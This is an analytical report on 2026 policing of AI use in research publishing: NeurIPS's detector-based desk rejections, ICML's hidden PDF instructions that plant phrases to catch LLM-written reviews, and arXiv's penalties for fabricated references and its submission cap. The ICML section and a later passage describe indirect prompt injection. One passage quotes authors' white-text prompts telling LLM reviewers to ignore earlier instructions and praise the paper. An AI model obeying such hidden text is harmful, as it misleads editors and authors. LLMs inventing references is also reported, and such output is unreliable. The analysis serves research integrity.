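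About 605 papers scored 50% or more on Pangram even with the smaller windows. The chairs took action on 301 of these, and their thresholds let the other 300 or so continue in the process. If Pangram was broadly right, most authors in the track had used an LLM for more than copy-editing, and only the heaviest users faced consequences.

Under the condition about declarations, two papers that both scored 60% could be treated differently. A paper whose authors admitted using AI survived, while the chairs rejected without appeal one whose authors declared that they had used none. This was fair if the declaration was false, but if Pangram was wrong, it punished an honest author more severely than one who had used AI and admitted it. The defence is that Pangram very rarely errs on unaided prose, and none of the FAccT 2022 papers reached 50%.

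Solo authorship breaks no rule, and many philosophers and social scientists write alone. It is some evidence, since someone who submits several long papers alone in one round probably had help. But the chairs used it to deny an appeal, where such an author could have explained. A previous desk rejection is also doubtful as independent evidence, because a style that misled Pangram in one paper would probably mislead it again.

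### How many rejections were mistaken

The expected number of false alarms on papers written entirely by people is small. The table assumes that people wrote all 969 submissions without AI help, which favors the critics.

| Assumed false positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Papers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | Pangram's own audits | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | The ceiling the chairs cite | 1 |
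| 1.9% | The most that the FAccT 2022 result allows | 18 |

At the false positive rate Pangram reports, a conference of this size would wrongly flag one human-written paper about every ten years. Independent tests of the detector on abstracts found similarly low rates. Even 18 wrongly flagged papers would be only about a tenth of the 178 rejections, so most of the rejected papers can't have been written without AI help.

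The true number of mistaken rejections could still be higher, mainly because the rule allowed some AI help and these rates are for text written without any. If 400 authors polished their papers with an LLM and stayed within the rule, each 1% of those papers that Pangram scored above the cutoff would add four wrongful rejections. Nobody has measured that percentage on whole papers, and Saha and colleagues' figure of 3.1% applies only to short peer reviews.

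The chairs' settings add some uncertainty too. The published error rates and the FAccT comparison used the default windows, but the chairs based their decisions on 100-word windows. Error rates may also differ for texts that Pangram finds only partly artificial. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted, but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. NeurIPS counted only windows in the "AI" band, which avoids part of the problem, but a paper with half its windows flagged is still mixed as a whole. The 22 papers that the chairs rejected over their declarations are the most likely to have been affected.

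The chairs also didn't set a tolerable false positive rate in advance, which Jabarian and Imas recommend doing. They chose cautious thresholds, but only after seeing the scores, and they named no error rate that the thresholds had to meet.

### The proof the chairs demanded

The 123 authors with a right of appeal had until 15 June, about two weeks, to send the chairs a link to an online copy of their paper with its version history. They had to mark a version from before any AI use that showed they had developed the substance themselves, the version straight after the largest AI edits, and the submitted paper. They also had to show by analysis that the AI edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the text afterwards. The chairs were willing to consider "well-motivated equivalents", and authors could withdraw instead of appealing.

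The Korean researcher who had an LLM translate a paper would have a good case if the score were between 80% and 90%, since the Korean draft is a version from before AI use. At 92%, the researcher could not have appealed, even with that draft.

An author who had used no AI would find the demand harder to meet, because they would have no AI edits to show between checkpoints. They could send an ordinary draft history instead, but authors who wrote offline in a plain TeX editor may not have had one.

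The appeal's criteria also differed slightly from the rule. The rule limited how much an LLM could change the wording, while the dossier had to show that the ideas were human and that a person had verified the text. An author whose LLM had restructured every paragraph without adding an argument might therefore meet the appeal's criteria despite having broken the rule.

The chairs defended putting the burden on authors. They accepted that an author could use AI responsibly, by checking every line and letting it rephrase only the author's own ideas. But a reader who sees that a paper is largely AI-generated can't tell whether its author did this, and the chairs thought it wrong to make the research community do the work of finding out. They therefore thought authors who use AI heavily should keep records and show them on request. They expect such audit trails to become the default in future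 years.

I find this persuasive as a rule for the future, but less so for May 2026, when authors had not been told they would need records. It is also hard to reconcile with the decision to refuse any appeal for 178 papers. If a version history can clear an author whose paper scores 85%, it could clear one whose paper scores 95%, and an author whose natural style resembles an LLM's is likely to score high throughout. A year earlier, NeurIPS had put each desk rejection in the track through two independent checks and was considering a public appeals process. Those rejections were about whether a paper suited the track, which is more a matter of opinion, but an accusation of breaking an AI rule does more harm to an author's reputation.

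### The argument after the rejections

One rejected researcher responded in a pseudonymous Reddit post. According to PulseAugur's summary, *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher objected to a decision based on a proprietary, uncalibrated detector and ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs. The papers scored between 24% and 69%, which the researcher took as a sign that such scores are unreliable, not as proof that the chairs had used AI.

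The comparison is weaker evidence against Pangram than it seems. All of those scores are below 80%, so none would have led to rejection unless the authors had declared no AI use. The chairs could also have legitimately used an LLM in papers for other venues, in which case the scores would be correct. High scores on papers from before ChatGPT would have been strong evidence against Pangram, but the summary doesn't include the papers' dates.

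The complaint about calibration has more merit. A detector is calibrated if, among windows it scores at 0.75, about three-quarters are AI-written. Pangram's score measures AI involvement and was never meant to be calibrated in this way. A threshold on an uncalibrated score can still work well if someone has measured how often it errs on the relevant kind of text.

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, asked a different question, namely whether the flagged papers are the ones a conference should want to reject. She imagines three kinds of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of their own writing, type B authors leave most of the thinking and the writing to an LLM, and type C authors have their own ideas but let an LLM write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags both B and C, so the chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B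 author is roughly

$$P(B\mid \text{flag})\approx\frac{p_B}{p_B+p_C}$$

where $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares of each type among authors. Hullman supposes that 40% of authors are type B and 20% type C, which gives two-thirds. If wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection makes sense only when this chance exceeds two-thirds, so the conference is exactly at the break-even point. With 25% type C authors the chance falls to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

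The shares are guesses, as Hullman says, but the model separates the question of how well detectors work from the question of which papers a conference should reject. Better detection would not help a conference that wants to keep type C papers. The NeurIPS chairs did not want to keep them, since their rule covered the writing, and Hullman notes that authors had fair warning of that. She doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as reviewing masses of questionable papers does. In the longer term, she worries that authors may spend effort on looking human to a detector instead of on research.

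One of her readers would reject both type B and type C papers unless the author explained at the start what the LLM had done. Another pointed out that one error in 10,000 matters a lot to the person whose career it affects, and that the risk gives authors a reason to pay Pangram to check their work before submitting it.

The appeals could have shown how many flagged authors had followed the rule, a count missing from all these arguments, but NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many of the 123 succeeded. Even that number would have been hard to interpret, because some authors who had broken the rule would have withdrawn and some who had followed it would have had no history to show. Pangram has since replaced the version that the chairs used, and eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* examines the company's claim that the new one has a false positive rate of one in 24,000. A conference that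 copied the procedure in 2027 would have to repeat the window tests and the trials of permitted uses on the new version, preferably with far more than ten texts.

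## Hidden instructions in PDFs to catch AI-written reviews

The NeurIPS chairs judged papers mostly by their style because they had little else to go on, but the organisers of ICML 2026 could check their reviewers using the PDFs sent to them. They hid an instruction in each file that an LLM would read but a person normally wouldn't. If a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and pasted its answer into the review, the review would contain phrases the organisers had chosen. In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers on this evidence, each because of what an author had done when reviewing other people's work.

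### Two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, but senior researchers disagreed about whether a ban was realistic. According to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025), the conference's chairs surveyed past reviewers before setting the 2026 policy. Only 74 of the 500 people asked responded. About 40% of them strongly preferred a total ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some LLM use. These figures are rough, but they convinced the chairs that any single policy would alienate many reviewers, so the chairs adopted two policies.

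Under Policy A, reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Under Policy B, they could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to assess the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. The chairs hesitated to allow polishing because it would rule out some detection tools, but they did so because about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use LLMs this way.

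*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submitting authors required Policy A for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main programme. Of the 16,824 reviewers asked in advance, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and half accepted either. ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and sent papers that required Policy A only to reviewers under that policy. About 63% of reviewers ended up under Policy A.

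The chairs say that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. But ICML also required anyone who had co-authored a paper under Policy A to be willing to review under it, so some reviewers had less choice than this suggests. Still, the review form had reviewers affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that breaking it could lead to the rejection of their own submissions.

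### How the planted phrases work

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of its inventors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. As ICML used it, the check had five steps:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, a program drew two of the phrases at random.
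3. The program added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
4. When the reviews came in, another program searched each one for the two phrases drawn for that paper.
5. A person read every match before ICML acted on it.

ICML calls this method a watermark, but unlike a text watermark, it doesn't require the LLM provider's cooperation. The conference hides instructions in the PDF and relies on LLMs' tendency to follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and usually treat it as a vulnerability.

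Rao and colleagues tested several kinds of phrase on LLMs from early 2025. An instruction to open the review with an invented citation, using a random surname and year, worked 98.6% of the time on average when they hid it as white text. An instruction to use a rare technical term worked between 45% and 95% of the time, depending on the LLM. ICML tested leading LLMs shortly before its submission deadline in January 2026 and found success rates above 80% for most of them. These results aren't directly comparable because the phrases and LLMs were different.

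### Why a false flag is so unlikely

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2). If someone writes a review without an LLM and it happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, those phrases form 28 pairs. Because the program drew the paper's pair at random, independently of the review, the chance that it drew one of those 28 is about one in 500 million.

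Rao and colleagues extend this to a whole conference by adding up the chances for all the reviews:

$$P(\text{at least one false flag})\le\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_i m_i$$

Here $|W|$ is the number of possible draws, in this case 14.4 billion pairs, and $m_i$ is the number of those pairs that review $i$ contains by coincidence. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the bound holds even if the reviews resemble one another.

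ICML put the chance of at least one false flag among its roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews at one in 10,000. Under the formula, that figure corresponds to about 27 coincidental pairs per review, as if every review contained about eight dictionary phrases. With only one pair per review, the bound would have been about one in 270,000.

The size of the dictionary matters a great deal. Rao and colleagues counted how often their candidate phrases appeared in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT. With a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, almost every review contained at least one, and the average was 4.6. The formula then gives a bound of about 46, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Their list of 109,989 invented citations averaged 0.032 matches per review, which gives a bound of about 0.3%.

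If the bound is too high, the method drops some reviews and phrases from the test until the bound is low enough, though it then catches fewer LLM-written reviews. It chooses what to drop before anyone looks at which phrase belongs to which paper. Rao and colleagues added 100 LLM-written reviews to the ICLR reviews and limited the chance of any false flag to 1%. The test caught all 100 with the citations and none with the technical terms. In both cases it flagged no other reviews, and the same was true on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

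The calculation doesn't depend on how people write, so, as with a text watermark, a reviewer whose natural style resembles an LLM's is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else. By contrast, at its 0.02% false positive rate on published abstracts, Pangram would wrongly flag about eleven of the same 53,000 reviews even if nobody had used an LLM.

The figure of 0.0001 covers only coincidental matches, however. A reviewer might notice the hidden instruction and quote it in the review to complain about it, which would produce a match without any LLM. A person therefore had to read each match.

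### The penalties

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the check matched 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all under Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had matched.

Most ICML submissions must name an author who will review other papers, known as a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 held that role, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for an active submission, so ICML removed their reviews but didn't reject any of their papers. The first announcement attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the chairs corrected it on 26 March.

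The penalty also affected co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if the rejected papers were of average quality, roughly 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. The chairs said they were enforcing a rule that reviewers had accepted, not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. They also thanked reviewers who had written to admit the violation, but didn't say how many had.

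Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, says the case shows that the community needs clear guidance on AI (Library Learning Space, 2026, summarising a report in Nature). Her comment fits Policy B, which drew a line between polishing and drafting, better than Policy A, which banned LLMs altogether.

### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that an LLM processed this PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. That is enough to show a violation of Policy A, which banned any LLM use. The organisers didn't need to decide whether the LLM had polished the review or written all of it, a distinction the detectors failed to make in Saha and colleagues' test.

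A match is much weaker evidence under Policy B. The policy allowed reviewers to give the paper to an LLM that didn't keep or train on the text, and then ask the same LLM to polish their review, so the planted phrases might appear in the polished version. The check matched about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 Policy B reviews, and ICML took no action on the matches.

Nine in ten flagged reviewers had matches in half of their reviews or fewer, so most of them probably used an LLM for only some of their papers or rewrote its output often enough to remove the phrases. Policy A reviewers wrote about five reviews on average. If the instruction worked 80% of the time, someone who pasted LLM output into all five would normally have had matches in about four.

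### What the check misses

Agarwal and colleagues say the check is easy to circumvent and may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and copy the answer. The method was public for almost the whole review period. Rao and colleagues tested some ways reviewers might try to evade the check, and found that the planted phrases usually survived some of them but often disappeared under others.

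The check also can't detect LLM use that doesn't involve the PDF. If the Korean researcher from the earlier examples reviewed a paper under Policy A, wrote the review in Korean and had an LLM translate it, this would break the rule, but no phrase would appear because the LLM would never receive the file.

Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped run ICML 2026, compared the check with an anonymous July 2026 survey and a Pangram scan of a sample of reviews.

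| Measure | What it counts | Policy A (no LLMs) | Policy B (limited use) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted phrases | Reviews with a match | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey | Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews not labelled human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The Pangram row covers reviewers who had accepted either policy and whom ICML then assigned to one at random. The three rows measure different things, so the gap between 1.5% and 22.5% overstates how much the check missed. Counted by person, the 506 flagged reviewers were between 4% and 5% of those under Policy A. The survey left out reviewers ICML had already caught. If its respondents were typical of the others, about a quarter of all Policy A reviewers used an LLM, and the check caught roughly one in six of them.

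Even that estimate is uncertain. In the survey, 165 of 732 respondents admitted breaking Policy A, but the respondents were a small fraction of the reviewers under that policy. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented, though adjusting for this barely changed the result. People who had broken the rule may also have been less willing to answer. The survey counted any LLM use, including asking for an explanation of a concept, which wouldn't put a planted phrase in the review.

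The Policy B column shows most clearly how narrow the check is. Nine in ten Policy B reviewers said they had used an LLM, but only 2.9% of their reviews matched. A low match rate is therefore almost no evidence of how common LLM use is, although each match is reliable.

Pangram's figures, by contrast, are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues counted reviews labelled "mixed" together with those labelled "AI", and other tests have found the "mixed" label less reliable. The difference between the two policies is more trustworthy than either figure, because ICML assigned these reviewers at random. The ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI by about 13 percentage points, so it changed some reviewers' behaviour, even though many ignored it.

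The ban had almost no effect on acceptance rates. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers it had randomly moved to Policy A and 26.5% of comparable papers left under Policy B. This weakens the argument that enforcement protects the quality of decisions, at least for the limited uses that Policy B allows. It doesn't affect the argument that enforcement protects trust, since many authors had asked that nobody put their paper through an LLM.

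Several survey respondents praised the planted phrases but called the method "already obsolete", saying that reviewers and newer LLMs could get around it. Others argued that unenforceable rules punish only honest reviewers. Some suggested that conferences provide their own LLM and log how reviewers use it, and many wanted organisers to judge the quality of a review instead of the tools used to write it.

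### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in its papers, but had different rules for reviewers. It planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use an LLM supplied by the conference on some papers and no LLM on the others. Reviewers could not give a submission to any other LLM, because that would breach confidentiality.

This time many reviewers noticed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he found hidden text in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion. He worried that other reviewers might have made the same mistake without correcting it.

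The organisers said they told anyone who reported the text not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who did not report it could still penalise the paper. ICML had reduced this risk by telling reviewers in its written instructions to report suspected hidden prompts and review the rest of the paper as normal.

Auer also objected in principle, arguing on LinkedIn that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the method a "poor mechanism" that might filter out some bad reviews but wouldn't solve peer review's larger problems. She thought reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the process. Shah reported "overwhelming support" for the ICML version and said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text with no effort. He helped invent the method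 and ran it at ICML, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the praise in the anonymous survey suggests at least some of that support was real.

The NeurIPS version may also have been statistically weaker. The phrases that The Transmitter reports include "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases everywhere, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, because the guarantee depends on a fresh random draw from a very large set.

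The false positive rate would then depend on how often people use those phrases. If each of two phrases appeared in one human review in 100, independently of the other, one review in 10,000 would contain both. A conference with 75,000 reviews would have seven or eight false flags. That rate is low, but the chance of at least one false flag would be far higher than one in 10,000. Shah says he shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, so NeurIPS may have combined the phrases in a way that reviewers couldn't see. The organisers declined to discuss the details because this would make the check less effective.

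### Authors' own hidden instructions

Auer's first guess was reasonable, because authors had been caught doing this. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden prompts in arXiv papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. Most of the papers were in computer science. One had a line of white text below the abstract that told LLM reviewers to ignore all earlier instructions and give only a positive review.

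In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the trick to a social media post from November 2024 and a paper from the following month. Both described it in order to expose it, but others then used it.

Some authors had a more defensible motive for hiding a prompt, which was to find out whether an LLM was reviewing their work, as they suspected. Philosophy News shows one author's hidden prompt in a TeX file on arXiv, where the commands that make the text white and tiny are visible. A conference that receives only the PDF has to search the extracted text for such a prompt.

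In 2026, ICML forbade authors to insert prompts in their submissions and said it would screen for them. On 14 February, two days after the review period began, it added that it wouldn't penalise prompts meant only to detect LLM use by reviewers. In principle, these are clearly distinct from prompts meant to change the verdict.

The conferences' check and the authors' manipulation both depend on LLMs obeying commands hidden in a document. An LLM that follows a conference's hidden instruction to include two phrases may also follow an author's hidden instruction to praise the paper, a risk that Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Providers have strong security reasons to train their LLMs to ignore such commands. If they do, authors will find it harder to get a good review this way, and conferences will lose their check.

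Authors can also influence an LLM reviewer through a paper's visible text, which checks for hidden text would miss. NeurIPS warned reviewers who had permission to use its LLM about a "gray zone", in which authors adjust the visible wording of a paper so that an LLM judges it more favourably. It asked reviewers to keep this possibility in mind so that authors who had written for people wouldn't lose out.

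## Rules at arXiv and journals

ICML could plant phrases in its PDFs because it sent the files out itself. arXiv and the journals receive files that authors have prepared, so they can't mark them in advance. They also receive many more submissions than they used to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

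Journals using ScholarOne Manuscripts, a submission system run by Silverchair, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Dahl (2026), who manages the platform, reports this figure in *Is Growth Always Good News* and puts the previous year's growth at 17%. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, while the writing has become worse. More papers need not mean more bad papers, but someone has to look at each one, and at arXiv volunteers do most of this work.

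### A one-year suspension

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a new penalty in a thread on X (reprinted in FlowingData, 2026). arXiv suspends authors for a year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an LLM generated. Dietterich's examples were references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary.

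404 Media described arXiv's rule as a ban for obviously AI-generated work, but the rule is narrower. As The Next Web points out, researchers may still use LLMs for drafting, editing and analysis. arXiv asks them to report significant use and holds every named author responsible for everything in the paper. Authors can therefore be suspended for a year over an invented reference in a paper they largely wrote themselves, but can avoid suspension for a paper written entirely by an LLM if its references are sound. arXiv's staff don't have to decide whether a person or an LLM wrote the prose, which is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

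Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about any it misses. After the one-year suspension, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv then accepts only work that has already passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. It typically lifts this requirement after three such papers, which can take a researcher several years, so the restriction may last much longer than the suspension.

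Authors can appeal against moderators' decisions, but arXiv sometimes won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper. Its ruling is final and comes without feedback. A dispute over a reference should still be easier to resolve than one over style, because an author can produce the cited paper but has no comparable way to show that prose resembling an LLM's is their own.

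arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as they agreed to be listed. If the Korean researcher's co-author had a chatbot fill out the reference list, both could be suspended. Sigurðsson described a gentler approach to collaborations with thousands of members, in which arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted the paper, and might suspend that one person itself. A member of a two-person team is thus more exposed to a colleague's carelessness than a member of a team of two thousand. If someone has added an author who never consented, arXiv treats it as serious misconduct and would generally refer the case to the relevant institution.

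Sigurðsson says the suspension enforces existing policy. Dietterich likewise told Nature that arXiv had already been punishing violations but had no standard sanctions. One critic told the magazine that banned researchers would work and publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't oblige arXiv to post irresponsible work, and that platforms need to cooperate. Without a shared list of suspensions, though, other preprint servers can't easily tell whether an author is suspended.

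### How a program checks references

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reports the largest published check of references. They used a program to scan 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive that stores them as structured text, so the program didn't have to reconstruct the reference lists from PDFs.

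The program kept the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. It looked up each number and compared the record's details with those in the citation. A mismatch, such as a citation to a kidney stone study whose identifier leads to a trial of eye drops, is usually caused by a mistyped number.

The program then filtered the mismatches, using pattern rules to remove garbled text and an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to set aside references that an author had merely shortened or reworded. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large databases. References found under a different identifier counted as errors, and those found in none of the databases counted as fabricated.

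Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published up to mid-February 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 rate. The "12-fold" figure in news reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other types, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

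Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye because they are specific to the topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. In a 2025 paper on a form of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked were fabricated and credited to real urologists. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references.

The timing suggests that LLMs are the cause. Chatbots spread through 2023, papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, and the sharp rise began in mid-2024. But as Practical Neurology notes, the audit can't determine the cause. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have become busier, and changes in which journals PubMed indexes could have contributed. The cause hardly matters for arXiv's rule, because an invented reference shows that the authors didn't check it, whatever its source.

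### How reference checks go wrong

Three independent reviewers judged 500 of the audit's entries. Based on their verdicts, the audit's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references labeled as fabricated were not. The reviewers agreed only moderately well with each other (a kappa of 0.71), which suggests that a badly garbled real reference can be hard to tell from an invented one.

These mistakes don't explain the rise. Nine per cent of 4,046 is about 360 references, or about 1.5 per 10,000 papers if they are spread evenly. That would be more than a third of the 2023 rate but under 3% of the early 2026 rate, so removing them would make the increase look steeper.

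The audit probably misses far more invented references than it wrongly flags real ones, and the 91% doesn't cover misses. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so it enters the audit only if a person or program has attached a real paper's identifier to it. Any invented reference without an identifier was among the 23% that Topaz and colleagues excluded, along with websites and books.

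Other counts are much higher. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) cites Nature's estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references. Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted in 2025 on four preprint servers, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. Preprints haven't been copy-edited, which may explain part of the difference.

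A broader check that searches for every reference by title would miss less but raise more false alarms. Suppose the Korean researcher cites an article from a small Korean journal, and the LLM that translates the paper also translates the article's title. Databases might not list the English title, even though the article exists and the researcher has read it. Older books, theses and local reports could cause similar trouble. To meet arXiv's standard of incontrovertible evidence, a person must therefore confirm each case, ideally after asking the author, before arXiv suspends anyone.

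If one in 277 of arXiv's September submissions contained a fabricated reference, as in the biomedical papers, about 146 papers would have qualified for a penalty that month. If arXiv had relied on a program with 91% precision and no human check, roughly thirteen of those papers would have had their authors wrongly penalized for a year. The true number of cases could be several times higher, given what the audit excludes.

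Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed arXiv's attempt to discourage careless AI papers but doubted that punishment would work at this scale. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), Richardson added that arXiv is in a "tricky situation" because its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality. The doubt about scale is fair if the aim is to catch everyone, but a penalty that reaches only some offenders can still persuade others to check their references. Nobody has yet measured whether arXiv's penalty does this.

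Journals have done little about the papers already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged remain uncorrected. According to Retraction Watch, the editors of one higher education journal co-authored an editorial that contained fake references.

The evidence will also become rarer as tools improve. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found almost no invented references, because these tools retrieve real papers and verify citations with ordinary code instead of an LLM. He still found small errors in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support, which a program that only checks whether a paper exists would miss. Sigurðsson expects arXiv's tools in general to be useful only for a short time, because AI changes and users react, and says the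 main difficulty is testing and deploying each one.

### Peer review or an endorsement first

arXiv has also adopted rules that don't depend on finding anything wrong with a paper. Since October 2025 its computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review. These had never officially been among the types of paper arXiv accepts, as The Decoder explains, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. arXiv may extend the practice to other fields if they receive similar waves of AI-written papers.

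arXiv chose a type of paper that LLMs write easily, but Elazar and Antoniak's counts suggest that reviews made up only about 15% of the AI-generated computer science papers on the server in 2025. A researcher who has written a good survey by hand now has to wait for a journal, perhaps for most of a year, in a field where surveys date quickly. The rule doesn't remove the work of checking so much as move it to venues like the NeurIPS position paper track, which already had more AI text than its chairs could handle.

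Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, according to Library Learning Space. Previously, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. People who have already posted in the relevant section of arXiv are exempt. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

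An endorser vouches for a person before knowing what that person will submit over the following years. The endorsement requirement should stop people who create accounts in bulk, because each account needs a willing endorser, but it does nothing about an established author who starts posting AI-written papers every week. Honest newcomers bear most of the burden. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can get an endorsement in an afternoon, while a researcher at a university with no arXiv authors has to write to strangers, who have good reason to be wary.

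### Two papers a month

The broadest rule, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two new arXiv papers per calendar month across all fields. Submitters may also have no more than three papers under consideration at once, a limit that dates from 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes on the social network Mathstodon. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion.

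Boboris explains that writing speed used to limit how many papers anyone could produce, and that with AI this limit may no longer hold. arXiv calls the cap a temporary measure while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators were seeing "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies cut into several papers, and dense AI-written text. According to Gault (2026), Dietterich blamed a fairly small proportion of authors, whose many weak papers delay other people's by days or weeks.

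arXiv counts the papers a person submits, whether or not it posts them, because a rejected paper takes up a moderator's time too. A paper that the author deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count. Nor do papers on which the person is only a co-author, so someone can appear on ten papers in a month if colleagues submit eight of them. Revisions of an existing paper fall under a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

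The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the cap by having different co-authors submit. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who submits, so this isn't really evasion. Counting each paper against every author's cap would prevent it, but would also penalise the head of a large laboratory for the productivity of fifteen students.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, and both months had 22 working days. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by about 3% a month on average, so the total shows no sign of the cap.

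The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the cap works. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and if they are few, ordinary growth can easily hide the drop. October also tends to be a busy month at arXiv. A better test would be whether moderators' queues are shorter and whether the share of papers with little substance has fallen.

Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output. Some of these are surely good, such as several long projects finishing together, but the cap makes no allowance for them. Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the cap, in a post that opens by disclosing that Claude organised the first draft from the author's list of grievances. Avasthi argues that the cap restricts laboratories with three papers ready after two years' work, students posting thesis chapters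 and anyone with a conference deadline, while a paper mill can rotate its submitters. Because rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month, authors also have a reason not to submit unusual papers that a moderator might reject.

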